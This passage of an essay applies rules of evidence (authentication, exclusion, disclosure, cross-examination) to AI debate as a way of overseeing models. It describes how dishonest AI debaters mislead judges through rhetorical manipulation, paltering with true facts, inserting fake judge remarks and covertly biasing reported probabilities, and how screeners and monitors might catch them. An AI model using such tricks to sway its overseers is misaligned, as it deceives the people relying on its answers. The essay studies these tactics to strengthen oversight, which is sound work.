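A better safeguard is to establish where a document came from without relying on its contents, as Rule 902 does for official records. A designer could fix a collection of documents before the debate, record a hash of each one, and mark quotes as verified only if they come from that collection. This would exclude useful sources that nobody thought to include, but a debater could ask to add one if a neutral program downloads it directly from the publisher. The program can confirm only who published the document, so the debaters would still have to argue about whether it is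 accurate.

### Evidence with no text to match

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. They expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

A step of reasoning has no source text to compare it with, so the judge has to check the step itself. In Elasky and colleagues' debates about code and maths, the judges that gained nothing from them made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check an argument. A judge that can use a calculator or run the disputed program doesn't have to rely on its own arithmetic. More capable models were more inclined to treat a criticism as something to check, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

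Tacit knowledge is harder to verify than a quotation. A model may have learned from thousands of examples that a certain chemical reaction tends to fail, but be unable to cite a document that says so. Courts hear comparable knowledge from expert witnesses, but the party calling the expert must show that the opinion probably rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The nearest equivalent for a model is to test its predictions on similar reactions with known results and show the judge how often they were right.

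A judge can check a live observation afterwards only if something recorded it. If a debater says that a website was down at noon, for example, a program that neither debater controls must have been logging the site's responses. Rule 901 similarly accepts a machine's output if a party shows that the process produces accurate results. Without a log, the judge has only the debater's word, as with Irving and colleagues' unrevealed coin. A designer should either arrange the recording in advance or tell the judge to give such claims no weight.

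## Excluding misleading arguments before the judge sees them

Genuine evidence can mislead as badly as forged evidence, so courts have rules that exclude some relevant material because it is likely to mislead the fact-finder. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski call these rules intrinsic in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). Extrinsic rules, such as the one protecting conversations between lawyers and clients, serve other aims and make fact-finding somewhat less accurate.

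### The error behind each rule

Suppose Dan is on trial for stealing cash from the shop where he works, in a court that follows the Federal Rules of Evidence (2011). Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, even slightly. Dan's debts are relevant because they give him a motive, although most people in debt never steal. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. It also keeps out irrelevant evidence, which would only distract the jury.

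*Rule 403* allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will prejudice or confuse the jury or waste time. In a theft trial, for example, evidence that the stolen cash was a collection for a children's hospital reveals almost nothing about who took it, but may make jurors want to punish someone. When the danger and the value are about equal, the evidence stays in. The committee note to the rule, in the *2013 US Code*, advises judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would work instead of exclusion, and whether the party has another way to prove the point.

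The hearsay rule would stop a colleague from testifying that Priya, another employee, said she saw Dan open the till. The jurors can't watch Priya answer questions or learn how good a view she had, so they might trust her remark more than it deserves.

Rule 404, on character evidence, stops the prosecution from using Dan's earlier conviction for theft to show that he is the kind of person who steals. The worry is that jurors might reason that because he did it once, he did it again. In German trials, by contrast, the prosecutor routinely reads out the defendant's criminal record (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024, *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*).

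Rule 702 guards against deference to experts whose work the jurors can't check. The judge must first decide whether the expert's method is reliable. Risinger, a law professor, stresses that the method must be reliable for the task at hand, rather than on average across the expert's field. A handwriting examiner might be good at spotting forged signatures but have no proven ability to identify who wrote a note in capital letters.

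### Bentham's case for admitting almost everything

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked the exclusion of evidence in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). English courts at the time refused to hear whole classes of witnesses, including the parties themselves, on the grounds that such witnesses had a motive to lie. Bentham argued that this often silenced the only people who knew what had happened. He would have excluded evidence only if it was irrelevant or hearing it would cause too much expense, delay or distress. He preferred to admit weak evidence and warn the fact-finder about its flaws. Parliament abolished most of the bars on witnesses over the following decades.

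The reply to Bentham is that hearing some evidence can mislead jurors more than excluding it would. Suppose jurors start at even odds, and a piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. They should now think the claim 60% likely. If the court excludes the evidence, they stay at 50%, which is 10 points too low. If they hear it but overrate that ratio as six, they reach 86%, which is 26 points too high. If they overrate it only as two, they reach 67%, which is 7 points too high, so Bentham is right that they should hear it.

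Exclusion can also push the parties to find better evidence. A prosecutor who can't use Priya's remark has a good reason to call Priya as a witness. In AI debate, a ban on unsupported appeals to what "experts agree" might similarly push a debater to quote an expert.

### Telling people to ignore what they have heard

Bentham's warning would be enough if people could follow it. Psychologists have studied a harder version of the task, in which a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence they have already heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The evidence still moved verdicts in the direction its content favored, and the instruction did not bring them back to the level of jurors who had never heard it. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007),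 summarizing the study in *Criminological Highlights*, report some sign that the instruction drew attention to the evidence and gave it more weight.

Jurors were more likely to disregard evidence when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. They resisted more when the judge gave no reason or cited an unexplained technicality. This makes sense if jurors mainly want to reach the right answer. An illegally recorded confession may be strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who disobeys the judge and uses it may well reach a more accurate verdict.

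In AI debate, a designer would exclude material only because it misleads, and could always explain why, so instructions to disregard it might work better than in the average courtroom study. Khan and colleagues' model judges started to discount unverified quotes once the researchers properly explained the marks showing which quotes were verified, although the judges still accepted some unverified ones.

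In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors disregarded neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. Better instructions can help. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, got the best results by combining four strategies, including arousing suspicion, giving jurors a substantive reason to disregard the evidence and having them commit to doing so.

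Engel and colleagues expected an earlier conviction to bias people judging an ambiguous theft case, but found no significant effect after several attempts. A confession from an unauthorised wiretap did have a strong effect. The published version, *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (2026), covers 1,432 participants and four remedies. Some participants were only told to ignore the evidence, while others also read either that this would take effort or why fairness required it. A fourth group could earn a bonus for matching the majority verdict of people who had never heard the evidence. The remedies reduced the bias but did not remove it.

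The result on convictions casts doubt on the assumption behind Rule 404 that jurors give too much weight to a criminal record. Several older studies found that jurors do, so the effect may depend on the case.

### One person to screen and another to decide

In a jury trial, the judge can examine disputed evidence while the jury is out of the room, and if the judge excludes it, the jurors never learn of it. This works better than asking them to forget something they have already heard. When a judge sits without a jury, the same person has to rule on the evidence and then ignore whatever was excluded when deciding the case. Courts usually presume that judges can do this.

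Wistrich and colleagues tested the presumption on American judges at five conferences. Some judges read a case containing only admissible evidence, while others read the same case with an inadmissible item added. In most of the cases below, the second group also ruled on whether to admit the item, and the last column covers only the judges who excluded it.

| Inadmissible item | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to disregard it |
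|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's taped admission to a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Alleged victim's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49% | 20% |
| Injured plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 (marginally significant) |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a police search | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% (not significant) |
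| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted of robbery | 18% | 21% (not significant) |

The judges also failed to ignore a settlement demand when they set damages. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges did better in the last two cases because appeal courts are more likely to review such decisions, but say this needs more data. The groups were also small, and in the search case the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point effect.

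Most of these items are inadmissible for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The taped admission was the best evidence in its case, and the judges who let it influence them probably reached the right answer more often. The experiment shows that judges find it hard to ignore what they know, which is a reason to have someone other than the deciding judge screen the evidence, but it doesn't show that the excluded evidence made judges less accurate.

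Wistrich and colleagues recommend favouring jury trials and having one judge handle settlement talks while another decides the case. They also see an advantage in clear rules over flexible standards, because a standard encourages lawyers to offer doubtful evidence in the hope of getting it admitted, and the judge sees that evidence even if it is then excluded.

The designer of an AI debate can easily have one model screen the speeches and another decide after reading only the edited transcript. If a misleading argument gets past the screening, the designer can delete it and give the transcript to a fresh copy of the judge model, which has no memory of the first version. The equivalent in court is a mistrial, which means starting again with a new jury. A designer who uses human judges would also have to find new ones.

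### A proposal to borrow the rules of evidence

A 2020 proposal described two ways to apply evidence law to AI debate. Developers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could screen out forbidden arguments before the judge sees them. The proposal's reason for borrowing from courts was that they have refined their rules over a long history of high-stakes argument.

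One reader objected that the people who changed the rules over the years may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. The proposer replied that truth is the stated goal of the rules and explains most of them. That fairly describes the rules' purpose, but Engel and colleagues did not find a bias from earlier convictions, which suggests that some of the drafters' assumptions about how jurors think could be wrong.

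Training debaters to avoid forbidden arguments doesn't remove the need for a screener. Someone has to recognise a forbidden argument before penalising it, and a debater that also earns reward for winning will tend to learn whichever version goes unnoticed. A mediator has the same weakness if the debaters train against it, but it can still catch a forbidden argument when the training has failed.

### What rhetoric did to judges of detective debates

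Liu and colleagues' October 2026 experiment gives some idea of what an exclusion rule would have to stop. They built 68 dialogues from four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Each gave a factual opening, an argument and a rebuttal. Every story had one plain dialogue and 16 in which one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four manipulations:

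| Manipulation | Change to the speeches | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | Information moved to where it would colour what followed | 9.2 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | Technical or legal-sounding words that added nothing | 7.2 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | Flawed reasoning, such as straw men and false dilemmas | 7.1 | 0.201 |

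Each of the 369 participants judged one dialogue, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. No single manipulation had a statistically significant effect, because few participants saw each one. Across all manipulations, the shift in win rate was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between a side's win rate when it used a manipulation and when its opponent did. A side with an even chance in a plain debate would therefore win about 59% of the time when using a manipulation and 41% when facing one.

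The researchers had six language models judge every dialogue so they could select manipulations that swayed AI judges. They regenerated a manipulated dialogue if no model moved towards the manipulated side or if any model moved away from it. Training a debater also selects for whatever sways an AI judge, over far more attempts, so the results may apply better to trained debaters than to ordinary speeches.

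An opponent who could respond might reduce the effect. Liu and colleagues rewrote the manipulated side's speeches but kept the other side's original ones, so the opponent could not point out fallacies the rewriting added. Some of the verbosity effect may also be legitimate, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason.

After the verdict, only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the type of manipulation. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising manipulation may help people resist it, but people who have just rejected a side's case may also be quicker to call that side biased.

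Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, the same side always spoke first in each story, and there were only four stories, so differences between them may explain some of this gap.

### Which manipulations a rule could define

Length is the easiest feature of an argument to regulate because software can count words, but a limit can also cut off a necessary explanation, as with Kenton and colleagues' limits on critiques.

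To keep jargon from misleading the judge, a rule could require debaters to define each technical term. A neutral model could also rewrite speeches in plain words, and the debater could object if the rewrite changed the meaning. Rewriting should work well in debates about detective stories, but in a debate about chemistry the argument often depends on the technical words, and a rewrite could damage it.

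Anchoring depends on the order in which a judge sees the material, and some part of every speech has to come first. Liu and colleagues already barred debaters from making accusations in their openings. A designer could show the two cases to different judges in opposite orders and average their verdicts, without excluding anything.

A rule can list fallacies, but a screener has to know the subject to apply it. "Either the cook or the gardener took the ring" is a false dilemma only if somebody else could have taken it. A screener who settled that question would be deciding part of the case. It seems better to let the opponent point out fallacies in reply.

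Some tricks are much easier to define. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without an opponent learned to insert remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. No honest argument needs such remarks, and a screener can recognise them without understanding the maths. A rule modelled on the one against hearsay could also remove reports of what an unnamed authority believes.

### Screening debaters who know more than the screener

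Under Rule 702, judges already screen testimony from experts who know more than they do, and the results are not encouraging. *ASU study shows 'junk science' used as evidence in court* (ASU News, 2020) reports that American judges routinely admit psychological tests, of which there are at least 350. Of the tests that experts had reviewed, only 40% were assessed favourably and nearly a quarter were rated unreliable. *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* (Palo Alto University) describes a 2019 study in which judges, lawyers and mock jurors were all largely insensitive to the scientific quality of psychological evidence.

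A copy of the debater model would understand the speeches better than a weaker screener, but it might fall for the same tricks, and people would struggle to check its rulings. Another option is to have the opposing debater object and the screener rule on the objection, as in court. The opposing debater is as capable as the one breaking the rule and has a strong incentive to point out the offending sentence. The screener then answers a narrow question, such as whether the sentence cites a source. Debaters would also object to sound arguments, so a designer should measure how often the screener removes the honest debater's legitimate points.

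No published experiment appears to have tested a debate protocol in which a separate screener removes misleading arguments before the judge reads them. Liu and colleagues came close when they had a language model check each of their dialogues against a rubric for good debating and regenerated any that failed. Every manipulated dialogue in the experiment had passed this general quality check. A screener looking for specific manipulations might do better.

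Their dialogues would suit a direct test of exclusion. One group of participants would read the manipulated speeches, a second would read versions edited by a screener, and a third would read everything but be told to disregard the parts the screener had flagged. The main measure should be accuracy, because manipulation can help either side. If both debaters use the same tricks equally well, removing the tricks may change few verdicts. Exclusion should help most when the dishonest debater relies on tricks more than the honest one does.

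## Requiring each side to disclose unfavourable evidence

Exclusion rules remove misleading material, but a judge can also be misled by an omission. Suppose a tenant sues her landlord after an old pipe bursts and ruins her furniture. The landlord's lawyer tells the court that a plumber inspected the pipe in March and that nobody complained about it afterwards. Both statements are true, but the lawyer doesn't mention that the plumber's report recommended replacing the pipe. Psychologists call misleading with true statements "paltering". Checking quotations or excluding arguments wouldn't stop it, because both statements are accurate and relevant.

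### What litigants have to reveal

In the US federal courts, each side in a civil case must start by identifying the documents it may use to support its case. The landlord can prove the inspection with the plumber's invoice, so this duty doesn't cover the report. But discovery lets the tenant request every document about the pipe's condition. The landlord must then hand over the relevant ones, including those that hurt his case, unless a privilege protects them or the request is out of proportion to the case. The report goes to the tenant's lawyer, who decides whether to show it to the judge. This works only if the tenant's lawyer knows what to ask for.

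Prosecutors have a stronger duty to disclose unfavourable evidence. John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery in which a man died, but said that his companion had done the killing. The prosecution withheld from Brady's lawyer a statement in which the companion admitted to the killing. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to the accused violates the Constitution if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. Later decisions extended the duty to evidence that damages a prosecution witness's credibility and to evidence that only the police have. Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Prosecutors therefore have to predict before trial how evidence they would rather not reveal might affect their own case.

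Lawyers must also disclose unfavourable law. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer may not knowingly stay silent about a directly adverse legal authority, such as a binding court decision, that the opponent has not cited. The landlord's lawyer would have to mention a ruling that landlords must act on a plumber's advice, but could still keep quiet about the plumber's report until the tenant asked for it. When only one side is present, as in some requests for emergency orders, the same model rule requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the important facts, helpful or not. Consultancy also has only one advocate, but the advisers in the experiments had no such duty.

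When a party destroys or withholds evidence, courts can also let the jury assume that it was unfavourable to that party. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. Economists' disclosure models rely on the same sceptical reading of silence. Since 2015, US federal courts have let juries presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only when the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them.

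### How often prosecutors and police withhold evidence

The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 147 exonerations in 2024 of people convicted in American courts. In 95 of them (65%), officials had failed to disclose evidence favourable to the defendant. In one of these cases, Sandra Hemme falsely confessed to a murder and spent more than 43 years in prison before evidence that the prosecution had not disclosed led to her release. The registry's next report, quoted in Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026), counted 55 such cases in 2025, about 57% of that year's exonerations.

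*Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2021) found concealed evidence in 44% of the registry's first 2,400 exonerations. In 80% of these cases, according to Amsterdam News (2020), officials had hidden evidence that undermined a prosecution witness. One such witness had identified a man as a murderer but told his own brother that he never saw the killing.

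The researchers warned that they measured misconduct in exonerations and not in all cases, as the ABA Journal notes, so these percentages don't show how often prosecutors break the rule. Finding hidden evidence is one of the things that leads to an exoneration, so concealment is probably more common in these cases than in other wrongful convictions. But concealment that succeeds can't be counted, and Gross told the UCI School of Social Ecology that most wrongful convictions are never discovered.

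The figures show that a breach can stay hidden for decades when the person who must disclose the evidence is also trying to win. Gross and colleagues add that officials rarely faced discipline, and that prosecutors faced it least often.

### Shared access instead of a duty

AI debate has mostly relied on equal access to the evidence. Both debaters read the same source, and they are often two copies of one model, as in the accuracy tests in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). If one debater mentions a plumber's inspection but leaves out the plumber's recommendation, the other has read the same report and can quote it.

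Equal access also makes an opponent's silence informative. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates did better than judges in consultancies despite seeing less quoted text. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent can't refute it, even without a quote to support it. But this holds only if the opponent would have known about a contrary fact and had a reason to mention it.

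An opponent may lack access to the unfavourable evidence if the debaters have different tools or records. If one debater runs a program and it crashes, a copy of the same model that never ran the program cannot report the crash. The judge may then wrongly take the copy's silence as agreement that the program works.

Debaters with the same access may still find different evidence. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 documents and each debater has time to open 100. If one debater finds a document that damages its own case, an opponent who chooses at random has only a 10% chance of having opened it too. A skilled searcher would do better, but the debater who has seen the document can also steer the argument away from its subject.

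Debaters gain nothing by disclosing a fact that helps neither side, such as the retraction of a trial that both rely on when arguing over whether a drug lowers blood pressure by five points or ten. They also gain nothing by admitting that both assigned answers are wrong. In 13% of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the question had a false presupposition or the supposedly correct answer was plainly wrong.

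Changing the models' goals might bring out unfavourable facts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative method and 49.2% with standard debate. But debate did worse here than in most other experiments, so the cooperative method's advantage might be smaller against a better debate protocol.

### Persuading people with accurate claims

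*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a ban on false statements weakens an AI advocate. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

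With no requirement to be truthful, GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the claims it made for the theories, and arguing for them raised belief by only 4.55 points. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by about 11 points.

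In about 15% of the conversations where the truthful model was supposed to support the theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to the model changing sides, but by these figures, less persuasive arguments seem to account for slightly more of it.

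A designer who gave debaters the same instruction could therefore expect some dishonest debaters to concede and the rest to be less convincing, though still able to mislead. The instruction may also work less well on a model that was rewarded for winning during training.

A reply can reverse the effect of misleading claims. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, a second conversation corrected the first model's false claims, and belief fell by 15.4 points, to below its starting level. But participants were also told that the first model had misled them, and a debate judge isn't told this. The second conversation also corrected false claims, so the result is weaker evidence about replies to paltering, which misleads with true statements.

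### Misleading models with true posts

Paltering can mislead models too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents select true fragments for each of 1,090 Twitter rumours from six news events, arrange the fragments as a series of posts and check the posts against the source records. No post stated the rumour as an established fact. Other models then read each series and judged whether it supported the rumour.

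Twelve of 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one example about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, the posts said that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was there when the attack began, and later that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although nothing in the posts gave the order of the deaths.

Having more models review the posts didn't solve the problem. A majority vote of five models still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that read the posts and all five models' reports accepted 58% to 70%. None of these reviewers was assigned to argue against the rumour. An opposing debater could have pointed out that no post said who died first. It would be worth testing how much this helps.

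Hu and colleagues also built a monitor to detect misleading selections. It checks whether any single post would establish the claim if it were accurate, and raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them establishes. Measuring which posts influenced a model most wasn't enough, because valid evidence produced similar patterns. The monitor flagged 91% of the misleading feeds and 4% of ordinary chronological ones. Showing its assessment to the models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

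A debate judge could use a similar test, but it would also cast doubt on sound arguments that combine several facts. When the researchers arranged posts in the same way around claims that were not rumours, the monitor found a post that established the claim in only 39% of feeds.

### What a debater can convey besides its answer

A debater with the right answer can also choose facts to influence the judge's beliefs about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe and chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict on safety, but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

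Which correct answer someone gives can be evidence, even if they chose it at random. Suppose the bridge has 40 cracked welds, and it is equally likely that 30 are on the north side and 10 on the south, or the reverse. An inspector must name one and picks it at random. If it is on the north side, the chance that the north side is worse rises from 50% to 75%. An inspector who chooses deliberately can make either side seem worse by naming a weld that really is cracked.

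Holland and colleagues' proof concerns a formal debate about a long computation. Alice, the prover, reports a probability for each step, and a random draw using that probability determines the step's outcome. Bob can challenge any probability, and the judge then estimates the correct value by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors, so Alice can bias every probability slightly in the same direction.

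Suppose each step should have a 50% chance of producing a 1. Alice changes the chance to 51% if neglected maintenance caused the damage and 49% if it did not. Someone who knows her scheme and counts the 1s could tell which she meant about 58% of the time after 100 steps, and about 98% of the time after 10,000.

The actual protocol would catch a lean that large. The proof shows that Alice can lean by up to about 0.04 percentage points with almost no effect on her chance of winning, but a lean of that size would take nearly six million steps to reach 98%. The result therefore matters more for very long automated debates than for three speeches about a short story. It also measures what the transcript reveals, not whether a judge would notice it or believe something false.

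As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging cancels most random error but leaves consistent bias, so a window of W steps can reveal a bias about √W times smaller than the judge could detect in a single step. In their proof, an honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias exceeds this lower detection limit wins at most one debate in 150.

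The debaters do no extra sampling at each step, but the judge must check a whole window instead of one step. By the paper's formulas, the window must be longer than 256 steps before it is guaranteed to catch any of the leans that the original protocol was proved to let through. Alice could also avoid the check by alternating the direction of her leans to keep the average near zero, and a reader who knew the pattern could still decode it. Most debates also have no stated probabilities to average, so this check can't show that a debater left out an important fact.

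### A disclosure duty for debaters

A designer could copy the *Brady* rule and require each debater to disclose any evidence that would seriously damage its case. But the debater would have to judge which evidence met that standard, and its reward for winning would give it an incentive to decide that none did.

Automatic discovery seems better. The program that runs the debate can record every document a debater opens, every search it makes and every test result it sees, and give the record to the other debater. Nobody has to decide what is relevant before the record is shared, and the judge sees only the parts of it that the opponent chooses to use.

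Requiring disclosure would deal with private information, but it could make the debaters search less, because each might wait for the other to do the work. The same concern helps explain why American courts generally protect a lawyer's own preparation from discovery. The program could release the records only after both sides finish a first search, then allow a second one. A debater might also avoid opening a file that looks damaging, so the designer should require certain searches or assign them to a neutral model.

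A neutral model could also help find facts that neither side would benefit from raising. Before the debate, it could check whether either side's sources have been retracted and whether the question rests on a false assumption. A rule like the one on adverse legal authority could require debaters to report such problems too, but neither would have an incentive to point out that the other had failed to do so.

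### Detecting what a debater left out

If everything a debater sees is recorded automatically, the program can detect a breach by comparing that record with what the opponent received. If a debater deletes part of its record, the judge could assume the missing part was unfavourable, as courts do with deliberately destroyed evidence. If the software lost it by accident, running the debate again would be fairer.

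Without a record, someone has to notice that a fact is missing from the transcript, and language models are bad at this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. Eight versions of the checker scored a flawed note below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note contained added or altered information, but only 50% to 63% of the time when something was missing, where guessing would achieve 50%.

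Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one worked better. One version of this method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones, and another flagged 37% and 6.2%, so both still missed most omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggle to identify missing text but do much better if a placeholder marks each gap. A record of what each debater saw would help because it would also give the checker specific items to look for.

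Debaters can't mention everything, so a checker also needs to know which omissions matter. Courts have to estimate whether withheld evidence would have changed the verdict, but a designer with a model judge can test this by adding the missing fact to the transcript and showing it to a fresh copy of the judge. The designer could count the omission as serious if adding the fact changes the judge's probability by more than, say, ten percentage points. The designer should repeat the test several times, with and without the fact, because a model's answers can vary by chance.

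A developer could estimate how often debaters break the rule by planting damaging documents where only one debater can find them and counting how many it discloses. Unlike the exoneration figures, this would give a breach rate, because the developer would know about every planted document, including those that stay hidden. The documents would have to look ordinary, or debaters might learn to disclose only the planted ones.

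## Cross-examining the other side

A record of everything a debater saw can show what the debater left out, but if a claim is vague, someone has to ask the debater what it means. In a trial, the opposing lawyer does this through cross-examination, and researchers have designed versions of it for AI debate.

### How a lawyer questions a hostile witness

Suppose Priya testifies at Dan's theft trial that she saw him open the till. The prosecutor, who called her, questions her first and should ask open questions such as "What did you see?" *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence* generally reserves leading questions, which suggest their own answer, for cross-examination. Dan's lawyer can then ask, "You were at the back of the shop, weren't you?" Such questions give Priya little room to add something damaging. The lawyer's questions must stick to her credibility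 and the subjects she has already testified about, and the judge can stop questions that harass her or waste time.

If Priya once told the police that she saw only the back of someone's head, Dan's lawyer will probably start by getting her to commit to her testimony that she saw his face. The lawyer then confronts her with the earlier statement. Since December 2024, *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement* has generally required the lawyer to let her explain or deny that statement before offering other evidence of it, such as the police officer's testimony. If she admits the inconsistency, the court may not need to hear from the officer.

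Until this month, federal jurors could usually use such a statement only to decide whether to believe the witness. They could treat it as evidence of what happened only if she had made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding, an exemption that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) described as very limited. An amendment from the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) removed that condition on 1 December. Jurors may now treat Priya's remark to the police as evidence that she didn't see the thief's face, if she testifies and the lawyers can question her about it.

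The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Many lawyers also believe that an honest witness has nothing to fear from it. Researchers can test both beliefs by staging an event and comparing what witnesses say with what happened.

### What questioning does to right and wrong answers

The review *Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) describes a 2003 experiment in which Zajac and Hayne took children aged five and six on a surprise visit to a police station. Six weeks after the visit, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered, then asked them four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later, the children watched a video of that interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, correct or not. If a child had said that she tried on handcuffs, the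 interviewer might ask whether they were heavy, then suggest that someone had told her to say it.

Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, and their accuracy ended up no better than chance. Nine- and ten-year-olds changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but they still changed 43% of their right answers.

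Repeating an interview can itself reduce accuracy, so O'Neill and Zajac later added a group of children who were asked the original questions again instead of being cross-examined. These children also became less accurate, but the drop was several times larger after cross-examination. In another experiment, a new interviewer repeated the original questions a week after the cross-examination, and accuracy recovered. The children evidently still remembered what happened but had given in to the questioner.

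Valentine and Maras (2011) tested adults in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*. Participants watched a video of a crime and answered questions about it. Half of them first discussed the video with another participant, who introduced false details. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister questioned the participants using normal courtroom techniques. The barrister knew that the imaginary client would benefit if participants changed their answers on four points. 73% changed at least one of the four answers, and accuracy fell by 26%. Again, participants changed both right and wrong answers.

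In both experiments the questioner challenged the witness's answers whether or not they were true. This does the most damage when most answers start out right. In a later online experiment, adults facing cross-examination-style questions changed 53% of their wrong answers and only 32% of their right ones. But about 77 of every 100 answers had been right at first, so they spoiled about 24 right answers and corrected about 12 wrong ones, leaving about 65 right. Accuracy also fell, from 73% to 65%, in a comparison group who heard only plain questions, so much of the loss probably came from the delay. Negative questions ("Is it not right that the lockers were blue?") did the most harm. Leading questions did no harm, and in a second experiment people answered them more accurately than plain ones.

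Lawyers value cross-examination most for exposing liars. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes an experiment in which some children were coached to allege a misdeed they hadn't seen, or to deny one they had. Cross-examination was better than repeating the original questions at getting the truth from children who lied. But it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations. A designer testing cross-examination in AI debate should count both how often it exposes the dishonest debater and how often it makes the honest one retract something true.

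AI debaters resemble expert witnesses more than eyewitnesses, since their conclusions depend on reasoning that the judge may not follow. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed vigorous cross-examination among the proper ways to attack shaky scientific evidence. Mock-jury research by Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination can help jurors notice that an expert's study lacks a control group. However, the lawyer has to know about the flaw to ask about it, and the 2019 study of psychological evidence suggests that many lawyers would miss it. An opposing debater of equal ability is more likely to recognise a flaw, though it can still miss one in an obfuscated argument.

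### Asking an opponent who doesn't know what comes next

In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, honest debaters often asked good questions, but the dishonest debater ignored them, pretended not to understand them or asked other questions in return. Judges then lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

Even a debater who answered could exploit an ambiguous word. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.) She supports this by claiming that there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first claim, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She has counted 5 twice, and she can do so because "between" is vague about the endpoints. Once she has to choose one meaning, her argument fails somewhere:

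| What "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Where Alice's argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints | 3 | 2 | The two ranges overlap, so the counts don't add up to the total |
| Only the upper endpoint | 3 | 1 | Her second claim is false |
| Only the lower endpoint | 2 | 2 | Her first claim is false |

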